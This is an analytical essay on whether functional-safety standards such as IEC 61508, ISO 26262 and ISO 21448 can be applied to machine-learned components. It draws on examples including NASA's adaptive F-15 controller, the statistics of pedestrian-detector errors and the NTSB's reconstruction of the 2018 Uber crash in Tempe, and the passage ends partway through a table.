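The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives more explanation in a new annex, which, according to Analog Devices' *desirable properties of software*, links techniques to the qualities they should produce in the finished program. Sovrano and Masetti list five qualities that AI may make harder to achieve: correctness with respect to the safety requirements, freedom from design faults, simplicity and understandability, predictable behaviour, and a design that people can verify and test.

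Analog Devices' blogger puts simplicity first among the reasons, quoting the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who observed that a designer can make software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. An expert system with 20 rules can be quite simple, but one with several hundred is harder to follow because changing one rule can affect which others apply.

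The same post objects that AI is non-deterministic, meaning that it can respond differently to the same input. Many trained models, however, are deterministic. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) points out that a neural network can produce the same outputs whenever it receives the same inputs. Training involves chance, but developers can fix the parameters before they install the model. If an engineer shows such a pedestrian detector the same image 1,000 times, it will return the same estimate every time. But the engineer cannot predict its estimate for a new image by reading the parameters, even if a person could barely tell the two images apart.

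A network that keeps learning in use is a harder case because its parameters change. It may respond differently to the same image on Friday than it did on Monday, so a test on Monday is weaker evidence of how it will behave on Friday. The table compares three kinds of AI on the relevant qualities.

| Quality | Expert system | Network with fixed parameters | Network that learns in use |
|---|---|---|---|
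| Correctness | Reviewers can compare rules with a specification, if someone has written one | The training data stand in for much of the specification | As for fixed parameters, and new data can change the behaviour |
| Understandability | People can read each rule, but large sets are hard to follow | The parameters mean little to a reader | The parameters mean little and keep changing |
| Predictability | Repeatable, though similar inputs can give very different answers | Repeatable, but the response to new inputs is uncertain | The response to the same input can change |
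| Testing | Ordinary tests and review of the rules | Mostly tests on representative inputs | Tests cover only the version tested |

Lundteigen's explanations of the annex fit the right-hand columns much better than the left. They refer to specifications that exist only through training data, and to software that people cannot review in the usual way. Ladkin's doubts also concern machine learning, not symbolic AI. He argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle "black box" software, whose internal workings are hard to analyse, and that statistical testing is a controversial substitute.

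The committee advised against expert systems for reasons that apply more strongly to neural networks, which its description did not cover. The reasons still apply to expert systems, whose builders often had no written specification, as Rushby had found in 1988. An expert system that corrects faults during an emergency also has to work in conditions that are difficult to test in advance.

### Neural networks in aircraft and industry

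Despite these difficulties, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its flight control system in the early 2000s. According to Ladkin, the aims were to let the pilot fly normally after losing some of the control surfaces, for instance in battle, and to improve some manoeuvres beyond what standard controls allowed.

A conventional controller and the network received the same sensor data, and the network's output adjusted the controller's commands. In a simplified version of such a design, the system compares how fast the aircraft should be turning with how fast it is turning. Call the difference *e*. The network calculates a correction *c* from quantities φ that depend on the sensor readings, such as speed and angle:

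c = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The weights *w* are the network's parameters. While *e* is not zero, each weight keeps changing at a rate that depends on the error:

rate of change of wᵢ = γ × e × φᵢ

γ sets how fast the network learns. Suppose the pilot commands the nose to rise at 5 degrees a second, but the aircraft is damaged and the nose rises at only 4. The error is 1 degree a second, so the network's weights change and the correction moves the remaining control surfaces further, until the nose rises at 5. If γ is too small, the correction comes too late. If it is too large, the system may overcorrect and make the aircraft oscillate.

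This network learns in use, so nobody could review its final parameters before take-off. Ladkin cites a 2010 paper by Nguyen and Jacklin, who describe the approach to verification at the time as Monte Carlo simulation over an "exhaustive" range of states. In a Monte Carlo simulation, engineers run a very large number of simulated flights with randomly chosen conditions and look for failures. These runs cannot be exhaustive, because speed, altitude and damage vary continuously and no set of runs can cover every combination. About 3,000 random runs without a failure would support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, but only for flights that resemble the simulation.

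NASA could accept that evidence because trained test pilots flew the aircraft over thinly populated parts of the Mojave Desert and could switch back to the conventional controls. The flights showed that a network could adjust the controls of a real aircraft, but not that an airliner with the same system could meet a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

Ladkin also describes an earlier NASA project as a success for neural networks, but he appears to be mistaken. In 1989 the crew of a DC-10 lost all normal flight controls and steered towards Sioux City, Iowa, by varying engine thrust. NASA then developed a computer system for flying by thrust alone, and used it to land an MD-11 airliner in 1995. According to Ladkin, a neural network translated the pilot's commands into engine thrust. However, NASA engineers' reports from the 1990s describe the system as conventional feedback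 control, with settings that the engineers chose themselves, so the trials are not good evidence about neural networks.

Experience from the F-15 project informed methods for other developers. In 2007 Pullum, Taylor and Darrah published guidance on verifying and validating neural networks, which they adapted from an existing standard for ordinary software. Other researchers at NASA worked on tools to estimate, during flight, how much confidence to place in a network's output.

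*Industrial Use of Safety-Related Artificial Neural Networks* (2001), a survey by Paulo Lisboa of Liverpool John Moores University for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, found that companies were selling neural networks for safety-related purposes. Some were in routine use for cancer screening and for fire detection in office buildings. The US Food and Drug Administration had already approved some of the medical products. The advice in IEC 61508 therefore did not keep neural networks out of all safety-related work, but we can infer little about how an IEC 61508 assessor would have judged products that reached the market through other regulators.

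Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly at the University of York tried to work out what a safety case for a neural network would need. Their 2003 paper, *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, sets four criteria, which can be applied to the pedestrian detector:

- **The network performs the intended function.** It reports pedestrians, and has not learned to report something that merely tends to appear near them, such as a crossing.
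- **Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable.** The same image gives the same answer, and engineers can explain how the answer varies from image to image.
- **It tolerates faults in its inputs.** A few dead pixels in the camera do not hide a pedestrian.
- **It does not produce hazardous outputs.** It never reports a clear road when a person is in the car's path.

Developers had no method for showing that an ordinary network met these criteria. The fourth is particularly demanding because it requires a guarantee, and a test score gives only an average. Kurd and Kelly responded by restricting the network. In later work they used network designs that engineers could translate into fuzzy rules, which are "if … then" rules that can apply to a degree, such as "if the temperature is high, reduce the fuel flow". Reviewers could read those rules, and developers could limit how far learning changed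 them. One of their examples was jet engine control.

Their approach resembles using a safe subset of C, because developers give up some freedom so that reviewers can check the result. The approach suited problems with a few measured quantities, such as temperature and speed. A camera image contains perhaps a million pixels, and nobody had a comparable way to turn an image-recognition network into a short list of readable rules.

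### Whether the caution was justified

When the committee wrote its table, most safety engineers lost very little by following its advice. They could operate valve Y with a pressure limit and a few lines of code, and a network would have made the system harder to check without making the plant safer. There was also no accepted method for showing how often a network would fail dangerously. Developers with a good argument could still use the exception. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the IET, a British professional body for engineers, still recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences can be severe and the uncertainty is high.

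The main argument against the advice is that it was based on inexperience with AI and helped to prolong that inexperience. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues note that the techniques in these standards come from practices that industry has established over decades. If companies avoid a technique because it has a poor rating, they build up no practice with it, and the next committee has nothing to standardise. Green and Keyes had described much the same circle for expert systems in the 1980s. The 2010 edition repeated the ratings of 1998. It described only one use of AI, which few engineers still had in mind, and gave them no vocabulary for discussing training data or test sets.

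In 2023 Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues still found no generally accepted approach to developing AI for safety-critical systems, and a year later the IET reported that there were no agreed norms of good safety practice for it. Researchers gained much of their practical experience in places where no assessor had to approve the system. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran desert races for driverless vehicles. No vehicle finished in 2004, but five completed the 212-kilometre course in 2005, and six teams finished a mock urban course in 2007. Ladkin points out that researchers on the ground can keep people out of the test area, so a vehicle can go wrong without hurting anyone. They could learn a great deal about driving this way, but much less about how to justify letting a system share the road with pedestrians.

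It is harder to say how much of the gap the standards caused. Sovrano and Masetti argue that the standards held back useful AI for decades, and suggest applications such as diagnosing faults in chemical plants, detecting anomalies in nuclear power stations and switching the heaters on railway points. These examples show what companies might have done, but they do not show that the NR rating stopped them. Several are also maintenance or supervisory tasks, for which part 7 of IEC 61508 describes AI support as efficient. A company that read the rating as a total ban may have given up uses that the committee had regarded favourably.

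Cars are an imperfect comparison, because carmakers could fall back on IEC 61508 and many of their engineers knew its ratings. But the car standard, ISO 26262, contained no advice against AI, and carmakers had a strong commercial interest in neural networks once these became good at recognising images. Shortly before the standard's second edition appeared in 2018, Analog Devices' blogger saw AI widely used in new car technology but could not tell which standard would cover it. This suggests that removing the AI entry would not by itself have given engineers a way to show that a trained model was safe.

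## Which requirements fail when behaviour is learned from data, 2012 to 2020

Carmakers' interest in neural networks grew quickly after 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in labelling photographs with categories such as "airplane". Its error rate was about 15%, while the runner-up's was about 26%. Within a few years, engineers were using similar networks to find lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in images from car cameras. Researchers then began to check whether such networks could satisfy ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles.

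### Counting the methods that still work

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 techniques in the standard's software part. They assessed the 34 that concern a software unit, the smallest piece that programmers write and test separately, and judged whether each could be applied to a trained model as it stands, after adaptation, or not at all. About 40% did not apply.

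Ten of the 34 unit-level techniques (29%) are rules for writing code, such as avoiding recursion (a routine that calls itself) and limiting pointers (variables that hold memory addresses). These rules make sense for a program in C, but nobody writes a network's parameters by hand. Much of the 40% therefore probably reflects the standard's assumption that people write code, rather than a danger specific to networks.

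In a longer report a year later, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) went through every software requirement in the standard. They listed 83 methods, eight more than before, probably because the earlier count left out the eight coding guidelines. They judged how far each requirement affected by machine learning applied and suggested changes. They also proposed 12 new requirements, mostly about data and training.

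The report also estimates how much damage two properties of trained models do, namely that nobody can fully specify the task and that nobody can read the result. A method that the standard highly recommends has a weight *R* of 2, and one that it merely recommends has a weight of 1. *C* is 1 if developers can still use the method and 0 if they can't. The score is the share of the total weight that remains:

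S = Σ(C × R) / ΣR

If three methods had weights of 2, 2 and 1, and developers could no longer use one of the methods weighted 2, the score would be 3/5, or 60%. Salay and Czarnecki averaged the scores over the standard's four integrity levels.

| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot read the implementation | 26% | 97% |

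These percentages count recommendations and do not measure how much safety is lost, because one good method may find more faults than five weak ones. A pedestrian detector has both problems, a combination the report does not score.

Researchers at INERIS, the French institute for industrial risks, examined IEC 61508 in *Locks for the use of IEC 61508 to ML Safety-Critical Applications*. ("Locks" is a literal translation of the French word for obstacles.) They discuss the standard's general concepts rather than scoring its techniques one by one, and find it unsuitable for algorithms as complex as those of machine learning can be. They suggest a new development lifecycle, a minimum level of transparency, and evidence of robustness from formal verification, testing and new metrics. Their conclusion agrees with the Waterloo group's about ISO 26262, but that standard derives from IEC 61508, so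 we would expect the two to have similar problems.

### No complete specification of a pedestrian

PED-1, the braking requirement for the pedestrian detector, sets out what must happen when "a pedestrian" is in the car's path. ISO 26262 calls for developers to specify each unit's behaviour in enough detail to implement it. That was easy for valve Y, because the program only has to compare a pressure with 2.6 bar.

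Salay and Czarnecki tried to do the same for pedestrians. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian, and an object more than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall is almost certainly not. But someone in a wheelchair is neither standing up nor more than 8 feet tall, so neither rule can classify them. The rules also depend on words such as "leg" and "torso", which nobody can define completely in terms of pixels.

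The training images cannot replace the specification, because they cover only the cases they show, while a specification covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of. An assessor also cannot verify the model by checking it against its training images, since the training program has already fitted it to them.

Developers can still write a partial specification. One kind is an invariance, a change to the input that should leave the answer alone. If *F* is the detector, *I* an image and *g* a function that adds snow to an image, then

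F(g(I)) = F(I)

This one-line rule covers an unlimited number of images. A tester could add snow to 10,000 photographs and count how often the detector's answer changes. But the rule does not require the answer to be right, so a detector that never reported a pedestrian would satisfy it.

Salay and Czarnecki would also require developers to consider whether they need machine learning. Developers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely and implement it with radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and ordinary code. This would partly meet PED-1, because a car that brakes for every obstacle also brakes for people. But the car would also make emergency stops for harmless objects such as cardboard boxes, and a car following closely could hit it.

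### Tracing, code coverage and design review

An assessor can trace a hazard in the valve program to a single line of code, but can trace one in the detector only as far as the model's file. Suppose the safety analysis requires the system to detect people in wheelchairs. No parameter is labelled for wheelchairs, and each parameter also affects the model's output for many other images. The team can link the requirement to the training images that show wheelchair users and to a test that counts how many wheelchair users the detector finds. An assessor can then see that the team considered wheelchair users, but not how the model recognises them.

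Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, and ISO 26262 lists three versions of it. Statement coverage is the share of statements that run at least once. Branch coverage is the share of decisions that go each way. Modified condition/decision coverage also requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a valve program with a single limit of 2.6 bar, testers reach full branch coverage with one reading above the limit and one below. Testers use gaps in coverage to find untested cases or unneeded code.

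The ordinary code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and it executes the same instructions for almost any image. A single photograph of an empty road can therefore produce full statement coverage without testing whether the network detects pedestrians. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that become active during testing. This measures something about the learned part, but a unit can be active while the answer is wrong, and there is no clear reason why a test set that activates every unit should contain every kind of dangerous scene.

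Design review is the hardest requirement to apply to learned behaviour. In a walk-through, programmers take colleagues through their code step by step, and in an inspection the colleagues study it against a checklist. Borg and colleagues reviewed verification methods for safety-critical systems that rely on machine learning, and consider source code review inapplicable to networks with hundreds of millions of parameters. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation*, a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, likewise finds that it is often impossible to walk through a machine learning system's decision easily.

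This is a loss because everybody knows what a pedestrian is, so reviewers would hardly need a specification to notice bad logic in a pedestrian detector if they could read it. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a detector that relies on the average pixel value of the image. It might score well if the photographs with pedestrians happened to be brighter than the others, but a reviewer who could read its logic would reject it at once.

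Some tools show which parts of an image influenced a network's output. Bojarski and colleagues applied one to a network trained to steer a car and found that the network responded to lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, who describe this work in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), add that designers mainly use such tools to improve their networks, and that nobody has shown the explanations to be complete enough for tracing requirements. Salay and Czarnecki warn that systems that learn to write the explanation a person would give may produce text that is easy to follow but has little to do with how the model reached its answer.

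### Test data and retraining

ISO 26262 calls for a test environment as close as possible to the real one. For the valve program, that means the same processor and the same kind of sensor. The detector's environment is whatever the camera may record in years of driving. The cars that collected the training images may have had their cameras mounted at a slightly different angle. Streets also change, and the data contain few of the most dangerous scenes because these tend to be rare.

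The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds that it is hard even to define how well a set of images covers the possible images. Almost every image is far from every other when they are compared pixel by pixel, so engineers cannot simply look for gaps between them.

Statistics can help up to a point. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) proposes that safety analysts use an upper bound on a model's true error in place of the error that testers measured. A standard bound for *n* independent test images, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

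true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

If the detector missed 30 of 1,000 pedestrians, the measured error is 3%. For 95% confidence the second term is 3.9%, so the bound is 6.9%. Reducing the second term to 0.1% would require about 1.5 million images. The formula also assumes that images on the road come from the same source as the test images. The National Academies note that the assumptions behind such guarantees do not hold in practice. If the team took its photographs in Arizona, a buyer in Norway can conclude very little from the 6.9%.

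A model can also score well even though it is the wrong kind for the data. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) describes four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. Their usual summary statistics agree to at least two decimal places, and fitting a straight line to each gives the same line. Plots show a loose scatter around the line, a curve, a perfect line with one outlier, and a set in which one distant point determines the slope. Engineers can make such a plot for two variables, but not for an image, which has perhaps a million.

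Suppose the team finds that the detector misses wheelchair users, adds 5,000 pictures of them and retrains it. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki point out that training can produce different parameters even from the same data, and that two networks can behave alike with very different parameters. The team therefore can't identify which part of the model changed and reuse its evidence for the rest.

The totals may not show the effect. If the old model found 970 of the 1,000 test pedestrians and the new one finds 975, the new model may have found 20 that the old one missed and missed 15 that the old one found. The valve's programmers had traceable code and could repeat only the tests that a change affected, but the detector's team has to repeat all of them. Carmakers now update software over the air, and Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026), in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive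 Systems*, list renewed validation and new evidence among the recurring costs of each update.

### Fixed errors that appear as frequencies

Dividing failures into random and systematic ones works badly for trained models. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that ISO 26262 considers only systematic failures for software, which are caused by mistakes rather than worn hardware.

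A detector with fixed parameters belongs in that category in one respect, because it repeats each error whenever the same image appears, in every car that has the same model. Yet its developers describe its errors with a percentage, as if they were the failures of a relay.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how both descriptions can be right. Let 1_f(x) equal 1 if the model gets the input *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let Pr(x) be the probability that *x* comes up in use. Then

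probability of failure = Σ 1_f(x) × Pr(x)

Training fixes which inputs a model fails on, so its failure rate then depends only on Pr(x), the probability of encountering each input, which depends on the world. A detector that misses everyone under an open umbrella and finds everyone else would miss 1% of pedestrians in a city where 1% have an umbrella up, and 10% in a wetter city where 10% do. Developers therefore cannot quote a failure rate for the model, as they would for a standard part, without specifying where it will be used.

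Ordinary software has failure rates for the same reason, as Butler and Finelli argued in 1993. Learned systems differ in what developers can do about a known error. Braband and Schäbe use a simple classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measurement. Suppose left objects average 0, right objects average 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The best rule is to answer "right" above 2 and "left" otherwise. Anyone can understand this rule, but it misclassifies about 2.3% of each kind of object because their measurements overlap. Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

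This conflicts with ISO 26262 more directly than the choice of category does. Salay and Czarnecki read the standard as requiring developers to treat every unit test failure as serious, at all integrity levels. Hardware may have a small failure rate because nobody can eliminate wear, but programmers can remove every software error they know about. The team knows that its detector missed 30 pedestrians and still wants to sell the car.

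Braband, of Siemens' railway business, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, would treat the model's errors as random failures. Engineers divide a safety function's budget for random dangerous failures among its parts, and the model would receive a share. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues instead that measuring software as if it failed at random is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design faults behind the failures. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) takes a middle position. It argues that systematic faults add to the overall failure rate whether or not a standard sets a target for them, and that careful design gives no evidence of how often the remaining faults will cause failures.

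In *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* (2021), Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues at two German workplace safety bodies write that the old division is "no longer tenable" for most machine learning. Their main example is a model that keeps learning while in use. Their conclusion seems too strong for a model with fixed parameters, since Pai's formula leaves the division intact.

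It is sensible to give the model a share of the budget, because its errors can injure people whatever engineers call them. But it is dangerous to apply the rest of the hardware arithmetic to the model. If a relay sticks in 5% of emergencies, adding a second, independent relay reduces the chance that both stick to 0.25%. If a detector is wrong on 5% of images, a second copy given the same images makes the same mistakes, so the chance that both are wrong is still 5%.

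### From errors per image to failures per hour

The National Academies call a 5% error rate on ImageNet excellent performance and set it against critical subsystems that fail at rates below 10⁻⁹. They describe the gap between 95% and 99.99999999% as essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues make a similar comparison with 99% accuracy. But ImageNet's 5% is an error rate per photograph, and the 10⁻⁹ in the safety standards is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. (The long percentage is also slightly off, since it corresponds to one failure in ten billion.)

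To compare them, suppose a camera takes ten images a second, which makes 36,000 an hour. At 5%, the detector gets 1,800 of them wrong. If each wrong answer were a dangerous failure, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow

10⁻⁹ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ errors per image

The gap would then be a factor of 1.8 trillion, much larger than the factor of 50 million between the two original figures.

That is too pessimistic, because most images show nobody in the car's path. The rate of dangerous failures depends on how often an emergency arises and how often the detector then fails. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) gives the permitted probability of failure in each emergency, in the simplest case, as L/D, where *L* is the permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour and *D* is the rate at which the function has to act. If a driver meets such an emergency once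 in 1,000 hours, D is 10⁻³ per hour, and a target of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour allows the detector to miss one emergency in a million.

Now suppose the pedestrian is visible for half a second, or five images, and the car brakes if the detector reports a person in any of them. The car then fails to brake only if the detector misses the person in all five. If the errors were independent, the probability of that would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, and a detector with a 5% error rate would meet the airliner's target.

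Errors in successive images are not independent, because whatever caused an error in one image, such as a person's coat against a dark hedge, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. The table compares three detectors, each of which misses pedestrians in 5% of individual images.

| How the misses occur | Chance of missing a pedestrian in all five images | Compared with the limit of one in a million |
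|---|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 0.00003% | Meets it |
| 1% of pedestrians are never detected, and the other misses are independent | 1% | 10,000 times too high |
| The same pedestrians are missed in every image | 5% | 50,000 times too high |

On a test set of separate photographs, all three would score 95%. Testers can tell them apart only by using sequences of images and counting missed people instead of missed pictures. A faster camera would not help the detector in the middle row, because it would still miss the 1% at 100 images a second. PED-1 allows fewer than one failure in 100 emergencies, so this detector alone would use up the entire allowance.

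A child who runs out from behind a van may appear in only two images before the car has to brake. Even if the detector's errors in those images were independent, it would miss one such child in 400 (0.05²) in both.

A car that brakes after any single detection will also brake for many shadows. Designers therefore usually wait for several detections, which makes misses more likely. Pai analyses this trade-off in a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign after detecting it in enough of them. From the limit for the whole function, Pai derives a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for the learned component. If the component misses the sign in 5% of images and the system needs six detections out of 12, the system would overlook about one sign in two million if errors were independent, well within the limit, but one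 in 20 if they always occurred together. Pai also treats failure through the whole sequence as the worst case.

The gap that the National Academies describe is real, but its size depends on how the errors cluster. It may be zero or a factor of 50,000.

### Requirements that still apply

Much of ISO 26262 still applies when behaviour is learned from data. The table, which largely follows Salay and Czarnecki, sorts some of the standard's main software requirements by how well they apply to a detector whose parameters nobody can interpret.

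| Cannot apply | Apply after reinterpretation | Apply in full |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for writing code, such as avoiding recursion | Specification: partial rules, plus requirements for the data | Range checks on inputs and outputs |
| Comparing code with the design model it came from | Test cases: images chosen to cover the conditions of use, with more of the risky ones | Tests of the interfaces with other software |
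| Inspecting the implementation line by line | Code coverage: the share of network units that the tests activate | Tests of memory use and processing time |
| Tracing a requirement to particular parameters | Fault injection: altering parameters at random to see what happens | Reducing the service safely after a fault |
| | Diverse designs: different kinds of model or different training data | A test environment that matches the real one |

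The column on the right matters because the braking program in PED-1 is conventional software. Every requirement applies to it, and its developers can use it to limit the damage from a wrong detection. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that when the detector reports low confidence for an image, the car should treat any object less than 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. This would make the car impractical to drive if it happened all the time, but it causes little disruption as an occasional precaution, and programmers can specify and check the rule. The fallback works only if the detector reports low confidence when it is wrong, and it often doesn't.

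Reinterpreting requirements is less reliable than it may look in a table. The old coverage measures had a clear meaning because a line of code either ran or did not. But if a developer reports 90% neuron coverage, an assessor has no accepted way to decide whether that is enough.

### Complex conventional software

Some of these complaints also apply to software that doesn't use AI. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki observe that ISO 26262 favours imperative languages such as C, in which a program is a list of commands. A team using a functional language, in which programs consist of mathematical functions, would have trouble meeting some of the same rules. Mattiuzzo and colleagues note that even a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that anyone can read, may grow so complex that traditional methods cannot evaluate its results in advance. Littlewood and Strigini had found little hard evidence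 that the recommended practices work for conventional programs either.

The specification is missing partly because of the task. Programmers who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand, with rules for legs and torsos, would still lack a complete definition of a pedestrian. By Salay and Czarnecki's scores, they would lose about half of the verification and testing methods. Conversely, engineers have trained networks to reproduce the tables that unmanned aircraft use to avoid collisions. Those networks are hard to interpret, but their outputs can be checked against the tables, so nearly all the testing methods remain available.

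Mattiuzzo and colleagues classify systems by whether proven methods can assess them, regardless of whether they use AI. Their examples of assessable systems include a conventional program that combines data from three optical sensors into a three-dimensional picture of a danger zone, and a small decision tree that looks for faulty sensors in an aluminium die-casting plant and does not learn in use. Their examples of systems that proven methods cannot assess include a driverless transport vehicle that uses machine learning to adjust its speed to avoid collisions. The vehicle keeps learning as it drives, and nobody can explain its decisions.

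The reply is a fair criticism of the standards but a weaker defence of networks. When a large conventional program fails, programmers can usually find the cause, repair it and work out what else the repair might affect, though this may take months. They have no such procedure for a network, however long they spend.

### Gaps that newer techniques have narrowed

*Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning* (2020) surveyed techniques for gaining confidence in trained models and concluded that showing the necessary level of safety integrity "remains a challenge".

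Engineers have made the most progress in connecting a model's score to the safety of the whole system. Pai's method derives a limit on misses per image from the permitted failure probability. Earlier aviation guidance did not include a method for this step. Developers have also produced complete safety cases for single components. Andreasyan and colleagues cite the SMIRK project, which produced one for the trained part of a pedestrian emergency braking system much like the one in PED-1.

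Formal verification now works for some small networks. For example, software can prove that no input within a given range will produce a forbidden output. Mohseni and colleagues consider complete verification infeasible for images and video because the problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that the work can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. Proofs also need a statement to prove, so they help with the partial rules about a pedestrian but not with the missing definition.

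Monitoring during use has also improved. Researchers have developed many ways to flag an unfamiliar image so that the car can slow down. But the probability a network assigns to its answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is right, and in 2025 the National Academies reported that existing methods still have difficulty determining whether the training data cover a new input.

There has been much less progress on interpreting the models. According to the National Academies, engineers still cannot inspect a large network's internals to find errors or gaps in what it has learned. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians, its developers have to find those cases by testing it on recorded video or on the road.

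## Rules and methods written for self-driving vehicles, 2018 to 2022

When developers look for a detector's mistakes on public roads, other road users share the risk. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. ISO 26262 deals with faults, and the car's driving system reported none during the trip.

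### The crash in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a Volvo to which Uber had added its own sensors and software, was travelling at about 71 km/h when its radar first detected the woman. The software then tried to classify her as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" and to predict where she would go.

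| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
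| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car starts to slow gently and sounds an alert |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her past positions, and it could not calculate her direction from a single position. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would stay in that lane. It was not programmed to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

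Uber had programmed the car to suppress hard braking for the first second of an emergency, because false alarms might make it brake hard unnecessarily. The human operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether, not if it could only reduce the impact.

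By a rough calculation from NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency, and it needed about 21 metres to stop with the full braking that police measured on that road. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so it might still have hit her, but slowly rather than at the actual 63 km/h.

The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as one of the contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely checked videos of operators at work. The division that ran the tests had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

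The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber set it to switch off in self-driving mode, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not able to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. With the factory system on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research organisation, Thatcham Research, got similar results with a real car and a dummy.

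### What a standard about failures would have caught

ISO 26262 covers cars in series production, so it did not formally apply to Uber's prototype. The table estimates what the standard would have caught if Uber had followed it anyway.

| Problem | Would ISO 26262 have caught it? |
|---|---|
| The classification kept changing | Probably not, because no part broke or departed from its specification |
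| The software discarded past positions and did not expect people to cross away from crosswalks | Only if someone had written a requirement that this design violated |
| The software held back braking for a second | Perhaps, because a hazard analysis would ask what happens if the car brakes too late, but Uber intended the delay |
| Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking | Probably, because developers must analyse the effects of changing an existing system |
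| Uber had no safety plan or safety manager | Yes, because the standard requires both |

The standard would therefore have helped most with the company's management. It offers much less help with a design that does what its developers intended. Braking late and braking unnecessarily were both dangerous, and ISO 26262 has no procedure for deciding whether the intended compromise between the two is safe enough.

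### Harm from a system that works as designed

ISO had already begun work on this gap. It published a preliminary document in 2019 and a full standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in 2022. The standard explains that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and addresses faults that cause departures from it. ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when there are no such faults, and its introduction says that their causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. Engineers call the subject SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality".

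ISO 21448 attributes these hazards to two kinds of insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the developers asked for, such as Uber's failure to provide for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the limited range of a front radar as an example, and *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives an object detector that misses too many obstacles.

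An insufficiency causes harm only in certain circumstances, which the standard calls triggering conditions. If the pedestrian detector from PED-1 misses people under umbrellas, the open umbrella is the triggering condition. *STEAM & MoSAFE* includes the missed object itself among the triggering conditions, along with anything that hides it from the detector, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

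ISO acknowledges that one could call these insufficiencies systematic faults, but it sets different measures for them. A team that learns about the umbrellas may improve the detector without fully fixing it, so the standard's test is whether the remaining risk is reasonable.

Developers sort driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they know about the scenario and whether the system behaves hazardously in it.

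| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
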